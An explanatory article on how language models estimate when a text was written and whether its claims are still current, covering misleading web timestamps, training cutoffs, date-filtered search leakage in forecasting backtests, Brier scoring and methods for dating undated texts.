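# How language models judge when a text was written and whether its claims still hold

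## What must a model know to tell whether a claim is current?

A language model, the kind of program behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. That writing comes from many years, but users mostly ask about the present, such as who runs a company, what a visa costs, or which version of a program is newest. To answer them, the model has to work out whether a statement that was true when written is still true now.

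In an invented example, a trade magazine publishes an article in March 2021 about a merger that a manufacturer completed in 2019. One sentence reads, "The company's chief executive is X, who took over last year." X leaves the company in September 2023. In June 2024 the magazine moves to a new website and republishes the unchanged article under that day's date. A web archive saves a copy in 2025. In December 2026 someone asks a model who runs the company, and the model finds the archived copy.

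### Six dates for one sentence

| Kind of date | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | March 2021 | When the text first became public; the author cannot have known of anything later |
| Timestamp on the page | June 2024 | When the magazine reposted the text |
| Capture date | 2025 | The text existed by then at the latest |
| Time the text is about | 2019 | Which events the article describes |
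| Validity interval of the claim | 2020 to September 2023 | When it was true that X was chief executive |
| Reader's present | December 2026 | The date for which the user wants an answer |

A timestamp is any date that a page, its metadata, a crawler, a search engine or a prompt attaches to a text. It may match the publication date, and readers usually assume it does, but here it is more than three years too late. The capture date is less precise but safer, because a page must exist before anyone can save it.

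A text can be about a time far from when it was written. In *It's High Time*, a survey of research on answering questions about time, Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) call the time a text is about its "document focus time" and give the example of a 2013 article about the 2010 Academy Awards. It is easy to confuse this with the time of writing because the years that appear most often in a text tend to be the years it discusses. Someone who dated the magazine article by its contents alone might well say 2019.

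Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines, has separate fields for some of these dates. Its *dateModified* field holds the date of the latest change to a work, and its *temporalCoverage* field holds the period that the content describes. Google's index showed *temporalCoverage* on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains in July 2026, a very small part of the web. Neither field gives the validity interval of a single sentence, which a model needs to answer the user's question.

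Database designers have long handled this problem by storing, with each fact, the date it became true and the date it stopped being true. They leave the second date open while the fact still holds. Ordinary prose usually doesn't record both dates. A present-tense sentence from March 2021 gives one date when the fact held, and the words "last year" give a rough start date, but the author could not have supplied the end date. The claim became stale when X left, meaning that it had once been right but events had superseded it. It had been false for nine months by the date printed at the top of the page.

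A wrong timestamp also changes what the words mean. Piryani and colleagues point out that the meaning of expressions such as "today" or "next week" depends on the publication date, and the same is true of "last year". If a text from March 2021 says "X took over last year", X took over in 2020. A model that dates the text to June 2024 would place the takeover in 2023, the year X actually left.

### Three judgements

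To tell whether a claim is current, a model must judge today's date, when the text was written, and whether the claim still holds. It can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

A claim's age is the time between the date of the text and the present date. With the correct dates, the sentence about X is five years and nine months old. A model that uses the date on the page calculates two and a half years. If the same model has no date in its prompt and assumes it is the middle of 2025, it calculates about one year. Together, these two modest errors make the old claim seem current, because a chief executive who was in office a year ago is probably still there.

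Age alone decides little, because claims differ in how fast they change. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, put the contrast well: in twenty years the capital of Alaska will probably be the same, while its governor is almost impossible to predict. A model may therefore know both dates exactly and still go wrong by treating a job as if it were a place. (How long various kinds of facts stay true is a question for measurement, and a later section takes it up.)

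Newer evidence can sometimes replace the estimate. Suppose the model also finds a company notice from September 2023 that names Y as X's successor. The notice settles the matter only if the model correctly identifies it as newer than the magazine article. The article has the later timestamp, so a model that relies on timestamps and follows the usual rule of preferring the most recent source will wrongly choose X over Y.

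### What a model learns in training, and when the learning stops

A model can draw on two sources of information: what it retained from training and the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it writes its answer.

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model processes a huge collection of text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for two models that anyone can download, describes a collection of trillions of tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Facts enter the parameters as a by-product, because a model is better at predicting what follows "the company's chief executive is" if it has learned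 the name.

This procedure does not link the name to a date. A page's date reaches the model as a few more tokens if it is in the text, but usually not at all if it is only in the metadata. Dhingra and colleagues describe one consequence, using the basketball player LeBron James as an example. Some sentences in the collection place him with the Cavaliers and others with the Lakers, each correctly for its season. A model trained on both without their dates may end up with low confidence in either team.

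After pre-training, a model can continue any text, but it may well follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer. People or other models write example responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The examples mainly teach a manner of responding, including whether an answer names a chief executive without qualification, adds the date of the information, or recommends checking it. Developers generally follow SFT with further stages that reward good answers, and call everything after pre-training "post-training". Anthropic (2026) describes this sequence for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 and lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

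A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. Developers commonly state it as a month. The model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it knows events in practice, is often earlier. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the "training data cutoff" separately, though both are June 2026 for this model.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, so the model was at least two months behind events on its first day. Developers need that time to finish the training and test the result. The gap then widens for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that Fable 5.1 will stay available until at least September 2027, when its newest information will be more than a year old. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the data for Claude Opus 3 ran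 to August 2023. The company retired that model in January 2026, about 28 months later. Claude Haiku 4.5, with data up to July 2025, was still in full service at the start of December 2026. Old models stay in use partly because businesses build products on a particular model and have to test a replacement before they switch. Models that anyone can download have no retirement date. OpenAI's two have a cutoff of June 2024, and anyone who downloads them can run them for as long as they like.

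For the question about X, the training cutoff determines whether the model's memory can help. Haiku 4.5's training data may include reports of the 2023 departure, in which case the model could correct the article from memory. If X had instead left in October 2025, after the cutoff, the model's memory would match the outdated article. That match would look like confirmation, even though it would only mean that both sources predate the departure.

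### What the prompt can add

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. The documents may come from a company's own files or from a web search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes one such system. The model decides from the user's request whether to search and, if so, writes a query. Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and the model may search again before it writes an answer with citations.

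To decide whether to search, a model must judge whether the information it needs may have changed. Anthropic says Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. A model that mistakes the name of a chief executive for stable knowledge will not look it up, so it will miss any newer information that a search could have supplied.

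Each search result has an address, a title, the content and a single date, which the documentation defines as "When the site was last updated". In the documentation's own example, a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon returns a Wikipedia page dated 30 April 2025. That date doesn't show when anyone wrote the sentence about Shannon's birth. This is harmless for a birth date, but it matters a great deal for the republished article, because a field defined this way doesn't record the article's original date of March 2021.

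A model can get the present date from its system prompt, a block of text that the operator of a service puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps use this text to give the model the current date at the start of each conversation. It also says that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build the model into their own software. Developers using the API have to supply the date themselves. If they forget, the model must infer the year from the conversation or fall back on its training.

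Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt it used for one of its models in November 2026, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and has a slot where software inserts the current date. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. If asked about a current officeholder, the model should give the latest name it has, say that the information may be out of date, and point to web search. The prompt also includes some news from after the cutoff, such as Anthropic suspending and then restoring access to two other models in June 2026.

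Operators add such facts to the prompt where they have seen a model go wrong. The software developer Simon Willison, comparing the prompts for two earlier versions of Claude, noticed that one stated who was president of the United States, because the model would otherwise deny it. The line was gone from the prompt for the next version, which had a later training cutoff.

A system prompt can also go out of date, though. On 30 October 2026, the prompt for Opus 5 listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the most recent public models. By 9 November, Anthropic had to change the entry to Fable 5.2.

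### Calibration and the Brier score

Often the evidence will not settle whether an official is still in office, and the best available answer is a probability. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims prove true. If a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to each of a hundred claims, about seventy of them will be true.

The usual way to score such answers is one that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Square the difference, then average over all *N* claims:

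Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Suppose a model reads ten old articles, each naming the chief executive of a different company, and seven of those executives still hold the post.

| Stated probability that the person still holds the post | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for all ten | (7 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 10 | 0.30 |
| 50% for all ten | (10 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.25 |
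| 70% for all ten | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven still in post, 20% for the three who left | (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.019 |

Saying that everyone is certainly still in post scores worst here, although it is right seven times out of ten. Saying 70 per cent throughout is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because it doesn't show which three people have left. The answers in the bottom row are slightly miscalibrated (everyone rated at 90 per cent was still in post) but score far better, because they separate the current claims from the stale ones. A low Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so anyone interested in calibration alone has to measure it separately.

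A model also can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. If the true chance is 0.7, a model that states *p* has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which equals (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* is 0.7.

Questions with more than two possible answers, such as the year a text was written, need Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. If a model gives the magazine article a 50 per cent chance of dating from 2021, 30 per cent for 2022 and 20 per cent for 2024, and the correct year is 2021, the score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. A model that relied only on the date on the page and gave 2024 a 100 per cent chance would score 2.

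## How do web pages come to carry misleading dates?

In the magazine article example, moving to a new website made a text from 2021 look newer than it was. Text can also look older than it is, for instance when sentences written in 2023 appear under a date from 2017. A reader may then dismiss current information as old, or conclude that people knew about an event before it happened.

### Old text under a new date

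Publishers have a reason to make pages look recent, since many readers check the date before deciding whether to read on. Google (2019) tells them not to "artificially freshen a story" without adding significant information. It also tells them not to replace a story with a barely altered copy at a new address.

Lancheres (2026), in *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date*, tried to measure how often publishers ignore this advice. The study comes from On-Page.ai, which sells a tool for updating web pages and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Lancheres collected the first page of Google results for 50 search terms in July 2026. Of the pages collected, 89 gave an update date from the past year and had an earlier copy in the Internet Archive. Less than 2 per cent of the sentences had changed in substance on 41 of these pages (46 per cent), and more than 10 per cent had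 changed on 35.

Lancheres calls the 46 per cent a minimum, because the archived copies were typically 41 days older than the update date, and any edit in those weeks counted as a change. However, the comparison ignored changes to bare numbers and short table cells, so a page that had updated only its prices would count as unchanged, and the true share could also be lower. The most suspicious case is a savings-account guide that showed five update dates between May and July 2026, each with the time 11:00:50. An editor is unlikely to finish five rewrites at the same second of the day, so a person or program probably changed only the date.

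Along with each page, web servers send a last-modified date, which browsers don't normally show. According to *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013), many servers deliberately sent dates that were too recent. This encouraged crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, to come back more often.

A model can also receive old text from a page whose date is right. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on their own servers and asked AI search services about them. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, sometimes answered from a copy fetched earlier for another user. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and they didn't show the copy's age. This delay can make a share price or a football score wrong, though it hardly matters for the name of a chief executive.

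### New text under an old date

A web page can contain text that is newer than its stated date. An editor may add to a list of missile tests for years while the page keeps its original publication date. Even if nobody edits the article, website software can fill a sidebar of related stories with current headlines.

Other publishers backdate on purpose. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton, 2023) covers 14,053 texts in seven languages from Reliable Recent News and WarOnFakes, two sites that Russian government sources promoted. Both sites used WordPress, which lets an author enter any publication date but numbers posts in the order they were created. A post probably has a false date if its number is higher than those of posts with later dates.

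By this test, 39.4 per cent of the Arabic texts were dated too early. For Spanish, German, French, Chinese and Italian the share was between 7 and 12 per cent. The average shift in each language was between four and fifteen days, but Spanish and Chinese translations of one English article came out 136 days after the date they carried. Heppell and colleagues suspect that the operators translated an article only when a campaign needed it, then gave the translation the original's date to make it seem timely. Only 0.2 per cent of the English texts failed the test, by two days at most, probably because the posts were scheduled. A model that reads only the text of such a page doesn't have the post numbers that reveal the false date.

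### Missing dates and midnight

Google showed a date beside only 148 of the 370 search results that Lancheres collected. Google's documentation describes that date as an estimate of when someone published or updated the page, based on several clues because any one of them can be wrong. Even a correct estimate doesn't show whether the date is that of the original text or a later revision. AI search services may also miss dates that human visitors can see. Chen and colleagues found that none of the services they studied read content that appears only when a browser runs a page's JavaScript, and some sites insert their dates that way.

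Undated pages are a particular problem for anyone who wants to search only pages from before a chosen day. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, compares three search services that developers connect to their models. Exa's date filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the chosen day, but it let through undated results, which made up 61 per cent of the total. Tavily attached no dates, so nobody could check its filter. Serper returned dates, but 12 per cent of them were after the chosen day.

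When a page gives a day but no time, software often fills in midnight, which makes the text look up to 24 hours older than it is. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,553 pages that a search engine had returned for questions about the war between Iran and the United States. Of these, 3,043 were timed at exactly midnight and 966 had no publication time, together more than half. Exact times were rarer for established news organisations (33.3 per cent) than for other publishers (58.4 per cent).

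Midnight timestamps can reverse the order of two articles from the same day. If an outlet publishes in the afternoon but its page is stamped 00:00, it appears to have published before a rival whose article came out at nine that morning. Mobius and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a scheme for paying whichever publisher reported a fact first. The share of the money going to established outlets ranged from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent, depending on how the researchers treated the imprecise times.

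In a larger set of news records, 2.9 per cent had an impossible publication date, because a web archive had saved the page before it was supposedly published. The records came from GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world, which lost more than two weeks of them in June 2025. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) rebuilt 281,620 of the lost records from web archives, taking each publication date from the page. In 15.7 per cent of the rebuilt records, the date had no time, and most of these were set to midnight.

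Klimin warns against reading the 2.9 per cent as a verified error rate. The conflict could come from a mistake in extracting the date, a change to the page or a faulty archive record. The check also detects only dates that are too late. If an article from 20 June carried the date 15 June and an archive saved it on 21 June, the check would miss the error.

### Archived pages that mix dates

A single file can safely be dated no later than its capture, but most web pages consist of many files, which an archive may have saved at different times. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, found images and other embedded items that were up to several years older or newer than the page around them. The archive typically displayed only the capture date of the main page.

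The main text can come from the wrong day as well. In *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023) studied archived copies of the CNN home page. From April 2015, the page loaded most of its stories from separate files after opening. The Internet Archive's usual crawler saved the page without running the code that requests those files, so the archive had fewer copies of the stories than of the page. When someone opens an old copy whose story files are missing, the archive substitutes the versions saved closest to that date, which may be earlier or later.

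As a result, almost 15,000 copies from April 2015 to July 2016 showed stories more than two days away from the capture date, and the largest gap was 90 days. Even the lead story could be wrong. In a sample of 600 copies spanning ten months, 45 had the same main headline. The page had no prominent date, so a reader would have had trouble noticing. Archives can avoid most of this by capturing pages with a real browser, but that is much slower.

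### An audit of date-filtered search

The most detailed evidence about misleading dates comes from research on forecasting. Testing a model's predictions of real future events can take months, so researchers often use a backtest, which gives a score at once. They ask the model about events that have already happened and let it search only web pages from before a chosen date. The test depends on the pages' dates being right. If later information reaches the model through material that was supposed to predate the cutoff, which researchers call temporal leakage, the model may read the answer instead of predicting it.

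In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries through Google with its "before:" filter set to the day the question opened, then did the same with DuckDuckGo. They collected 38,879 pages from Google, about 100 per question, and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

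They then had gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, read each page together with the question and its correct answer. The model scored any later information from 0 to 4.

| Score | What the later information does | Google: questions with at least one page at this score or higher | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: there is none, or it is irrelevant | – | – |
| 1 | Concerns the topic but does not help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
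| 2 | Gives a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Gives a major signal, or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These percentages count questions for which at least one of about a hundred pages leaked. A system that reads only the top ten results would encounter fewer leaks. About a third of the individual pages contained some later information (33.2 per cent on Google and 34.5 per cent on DuckDuckGo), though much of it could be harmless. The share on Google was about 46 per cent for questions from 2021 and 2022, but 26.6 per cent for those from 2025. Older pages have had more time to change, so their dates are less reliable.

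El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways the information got through, one of which was through pages updated after they were first published. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a missile database that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had first published in 2017 and updated with launches up to 2023.

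For the same question, the filter also returned an article from 2016. The article's text contained nothing from after 2016, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer.

Wrong metadata caused the problem in another case, a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One search result was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text said that Finland had joined in 2023. This page would have passed the second check that many developers add, in which software reads the date on each page and discards recent pages.

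A page can also leak later information by what it leaves out. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The date filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that showed no war, so a reader could reasonably infer that none had happened. The page's address contains "2025/06", which dates it to almost four years after the chosen date.

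### How much leaked pages improve a forecast

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues picked 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which at least one Google result revealed the answer. They asked gpt-oss-120b for forecasts, giving it a different selection of the pages each time.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 |
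| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so the model did little better than that with more than seventy legitimate pages. With about five leaking pages, its error fell by more than half. However, the researchers chose questions with a revealing page and gave the model the leaking pages without the others. The improvement is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, where those few pages would be mixed with dozens of legitimate ones and some questions would have no revealing page.

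Another weakness is that the same model both judged the pages and made the forecasts. If it misread a page as revealing an answer, it could make the same mistake when forecasting. El Lahib and colleagues had two people score 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same score for 76.1 per cent of them, with scores 0 and 1 treated as equal. That agreement is good enough to show widespread leakage, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The model saw only selected passages of long pages, so it may have missed some leaks. The study also covers just two search engines and one source of questions, and it does not test any remedy.

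In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of relying on a single model by using different models to forecast, filter pages and audit the results. Four models answered 300 questions about events from March to September 2026. They scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without search, and 72 to 73 with search when a date filter was the only safeguard. When another model, which did not see the question, also removed search results that mentioned later events, scores fell to between 56 and 61.

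Even the least affected model differed by 12.65 points between the last two conditions. All 27 model set-ups in the main experiment were within 11 points of each other, so a careless date filter could matter more than the choice of model. Leakage explains only part of the difference, because the content filter removed more than half of the results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of coming events. Ma and colleagues also found later facts in 137 of 10,000 results that had passed the filter.

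*ForecastGym* also found that filtered search results leaked answers. One of Google's Gemini models achieved Brier scores of 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. Both were far better than any model or prediction market achieved on questions whose outcomes nobody knew yet. The results that leaked answers were mostly final scores, company earnings and lists of software changes.

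*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, reaches a milder conclusion. It estimates that only 1.65 per cent of search results leaked, and removing every suspicious result made no material difference to performance. Yet a rate that low is still compatible with leaks on most questions if a system reads enough pages. If each result had an independent 1.65 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 15 per cent in ten results and 81 per cent in a hundred:

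1 − (1 − 0.0165)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81

Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower the second figure. Still, the figures differ partly because one study counted results and the other counted questions. The systems also used different search services and questions, so no single leakage rate applies everywhere.

### Leakage when every date is right

A search that returns only old, unchanged pages can still hint at later events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the search engine ranks those pages with today's software. When they searched for "wuhan" and filtered for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A search for "jan 6" before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral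 College works, apparently because of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A forecaster who saw these results could guess that something important was going to happen.

Paleka and colleagues infer this from examples and cannot prove why a particular page ranked highly. Removing suspicious pages would not help, since nothing is wrong with the pages themselves. The researchers suggest ranking pages by a simple count of matching words, or with a model trained before the chosen date, but acknowledge that either method might return much worse results.

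The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and researchers put the question to a model in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a model that knows the researchers already have the answer can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of one earlier set of test questions had this flaw, because its creators had kept only questions with an early outcome.

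Later information can also come from the model's memory, because its training data may extend past its stated cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and returned no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that the cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly placed the meeting in San Francisco on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

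El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing models on frozen copies of pages with reliable capture dates. FutureSearch, a company that evaluates forecasting systems, stores such copies before the outcomes are known. Its test still uses live Google results to decide which stored pages to show and in what order, so later events can influence the selection but not the text.

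## How can the date of an undated text be inferred from its contents?

If a page has no reliable date, its wording still limits when someone could have written it. Document dating is the task of estimating when a text was written. A dating system takes the text and returns a year, a decade or a probability for each of several periods.

### What the clues can establish

The firmest clue is the latest event that the text reports as having happened. A page that gives an election result can't be older than the result, so the event sets the page's earliest possible date. Events that the writer only expects don't set this limit, since an article can discuss the 2028 Olympics years ahead. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had a language model check whether web pages were public before a chosen day. The model had to accept forecasts and plans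 published before that day, even if they concerned later events.

The text can't set a latest possible date in the same way, because anyone can write about 2019 in 2026. That limit has to come from outside the text, for example from a capture date. For the magazine article about the 2019 merger, the two limits give a range of 2019 to 2025. A reader who knows that X became chief executive in 2020 can narrow the range much further, since the words "took over last year" then point to 2021.

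Events that a text omits are weaker evidence of its date than events it mentions. The article doesn't mention that X left in September 2023, which suggests an earlier date, but how strongly depends on how likely a later writer would have been to mention it. If four out of five later articles about the company's leadership would mention the departure, the omission divides the odds of a later date by five. In an article about the company's machine tools, the same omission would barely change the odds.

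Tense can also help date a text. "The museum will open in 2024" suggests that the text was written before the opening, though the writer could have copied the sentence from an old press release.

Vocabulary and style can help date a text even when it mentions no events. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026) compares two explanations of why blood flows. A medical textbook from 1888 refers to the "real cause", while a present-day language model refers to the "primary driver". All of these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. Such clues can separate one half-century from another, but they are of little use for telling 2021 from 2024. New names are better for that, since a text that mentions ChatGPT is very unlikely to predate its release in November 2022.

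### Weighing the text against the timestamp

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, combines these clues with whatever date the page carries:

P(date | text, timestamp) ∝ P(text | date) × P(timestamp | date) × P(date)

The left side is the probability of a candidate date, given the text and the timestamp. P(text | date) is the probability that someone writing at that date would produce such a text. P(timestamp | date) is the probability that a text from that date would have that timestamp, and P(date) is how common texts from that date are in general. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one multiplies the three numbers for each date, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

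In an invented example, a guide to a city's trams has a 2026 timestamp. It mentions a "new" line that opened in January 2022, says the city "will open" an airport extension in 2024, and explains how to buy paper tickets, which the city abolished in 2025. The example assumes that nine in ten pages written in 2026 carry a 2026 timestamp. It also assumes that one in ten of the site's older pages carries one, because the publisher has refreshed their dates. Each year from 2022 to 2026 is equally likely beforehand, so P(date) makes no difference.

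| Year of writing | Text (relative likelihood) | Chance of a 2026 timestamp | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2023 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 2025 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.5% |

Only the ratios in the second column matter. They mean that a writer in 2022 was a hundred times as likely as one in 2026 to produce this text. The timestamp favours 2026 over 2022 by nine to one, so combining the two pieces of evidence makes 2022 about eleven times as likely as 2026. The timestamp alone would have given 2026 a probability of 69 per cent.

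The result depends heavily on how reliable the site's dates are. If only one in a thousand of its older pages carried a 2026 date, the probability that the same text was written in 2026 would be 82 per cent. Some sources have very unreliable dates. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of forecasting from news, uses 17.4 million articles that a crawler collected between June 2024 and September 2025. Their stated publication dates run from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers used the time of the crawl instead.

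Multiplying the first two terms assumes that the text and the timestamp are independent once the true date is fixed. This fails when a publisher refreshes the timestamp and also changes "the best phones of 2025" to "the best phones of 2026" in the heading. Both changes come from one decision, but multiplying the terms counts them as two independent pieces of evidence. The exact version replaces P(timestamp | date) with P(timestamp | date, text), which is much harder to estimate.

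The last term, P(date), matters most when a text is short. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (HTR stands for handwritten text recognition), Repushko and Chepel (2026) tested how well software can date Greek papyri from imperfect transcriptions. The papyri span more than a thousand years, but 29 per cent of those in the dating test come from the second century CE. A scrap with only a few legible letters should therefore get a higher probability for that century than for most others. This is a very rough guide, since giving every papyrus the middle date of the collection produces an average error of 184 years.

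### From word counts to neural classifiers

Early systems estimated P(text | date) by counting words. According to a survey by Piryani and colleagues, in 2005 de Jong and colleagues built a separate model of word frequencies for each period. They assigned an undated text to the period whose model gave its words the highest probability. For example, if "wireless" made up one word in 10,000 in the 1930s and one in 100,000 in the 1980s, each occurrence would favour the 1930s over the 1980s by ten to one.

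The simplest version multiplies these ratios for all the words in the text, as if the words were independent. But an article that uses "wireless" once will probably use it again, and the second occurrence adds little new information. The resulting probabilities tend to be much too extreme, even when the system picks the right period.

Later researchers added grammatical features and common word combinations. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) tested how well texts can be dated from their remaining words after software has removed every date from the training and test texts. *Shamela* (2016) applied period models to a large historical collection of Arabic texts, and the correct period was among the top three guesses more than 70 per cent of the time. The method often placed texts from other periods in the two periods with the most training material, probably because more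 material had produced better models. The same kind of error could make date estimates for undated web pages too recent, since much of the text online comes from recent years.

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) used small neural language models instead of word counts. They trained five models, each on 10 million tokens from a different period between 1750 and 1940. Each model predicted text from its own period best, and its predictions became steadily worse for older and newer text. In a sentence about a conversation "in the station at Fort Wayne", the model for 1750 to 1820 gave the word "station" a much lower probability than the later models did, because railways spread in the 1840s and 1850s.

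Other researchers looked for traces that a page leaves elsewhere. *Carbon Dating The Web* introduced Carbon Date, a program that looks up a page's first archived copy, the first tweet that links to it and the first shortened link to it. It also checks Google's crawl date, links from other pages and the server's last-modified date. An address must exist before anyone can link to it or archive it, so each of these sets a latest possible date for the page's first appearance.

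In a test on 1,200 pages with known dates, Carbon Date produced an estimate for 75.9 per cent of them, and 32.8 per cent had the correct date. Google's crawl date gave the closest estimate for 370 pages, the first tweet for 236 and the first archived copy for 152. Archives alone were not enough because they had saved only 16 to 79 per cent of pages, depending on where researchers sampled them, and often long after publication. Even a correct estimate dates only the page's address, and the text there may have changed since.

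*Text2Time* (Gunasekaran, Babrich and colleagues, 2023) trained BERT, a pre-trained language model often adapted to sort texts into categories, to predict the decade in which a news article was published. The researchers collected 367,809 *New York Times* articles from the 1960s to the 2010s. Some of the downloaded articles included their publication date, which the model could have used instead of the rest of the text, so the researchers deleted these dates, along with stock phrases that the newspaper's website had added.

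BERT identified the right decade for 82 per cent of the test articles, compared with 63 per cent for a word-counting method. Most of its wrong answers were nearby decades. It did best on the 1970s (95 per cent) and worst on the 2000s (60 per cent), where word counting was more accurate. When Gunasekaran and colleagues also removed every year mentioned in the articles, accuracy fell only to about 79 per cent. The names and topics that remained could still help date an article. For example, a hockey fan could date one sample article without seeing a year because it reports a play-off between the Islanders and the Rangers.

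Length may also have helped the classifier. Half of the articles from the 1960s had 35 words or fewer, while the median for the 2010s was 214. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the test with long articles cut to the average length. But the short articles from the 1960s stayed short, so the classifier could still have used their length.

### How precisely can style date a passage?

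The predictor that Underwood and colleagues built for *Chronologic* shows how uncertain dating remains when a system has only a short passage. *Chronologic* tests how well language models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930, and the predictor judges whether the models' style fits the requested year. The researchers trained it on passages from 4,325 texts by human writers. They took 2,000 passages from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s, 66,000 in all, and made sure that no author appeared in both the training and the test passages.

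The predictor gives a probability for each of 36 ten-year bins between 1680 and 2040. In training, the target for a passage from 1883, for example, was a bell curve centred on that year, with a standard deviation of 15 years. An error of one decade therefore brought a much smaller penalty than an error of ten.

Underwood and colleagues measured its error with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to dates. For each possible cut-off year, the score takes the predicted probability that the text is from that year or earlier, subtracts the true value (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't), and squares the result. It then adds up the squares. If a predictor gives 1880 and 1900 a 50 per cent chance each and the answer is 1880, it is off by 0.5 at each of the twenty cut-off years from 1880 to 1899, so the score is 20 × 0.25, or 5 years. If a predictor names a single year, its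 score is the number of years between that year and the true date.

On new passages from 1831 to 1930, the average score was 16.7 years. That is good enough to tell an early Victorian text from one written in the 1920s, but not to tell whether a web page dates from 2021 or 2024. If the predictor gives a date of 1907 for a passage supposedly from 1880, Underwood and colleagues check where it places genuine passages of the same age and length before drawing a conclusion.

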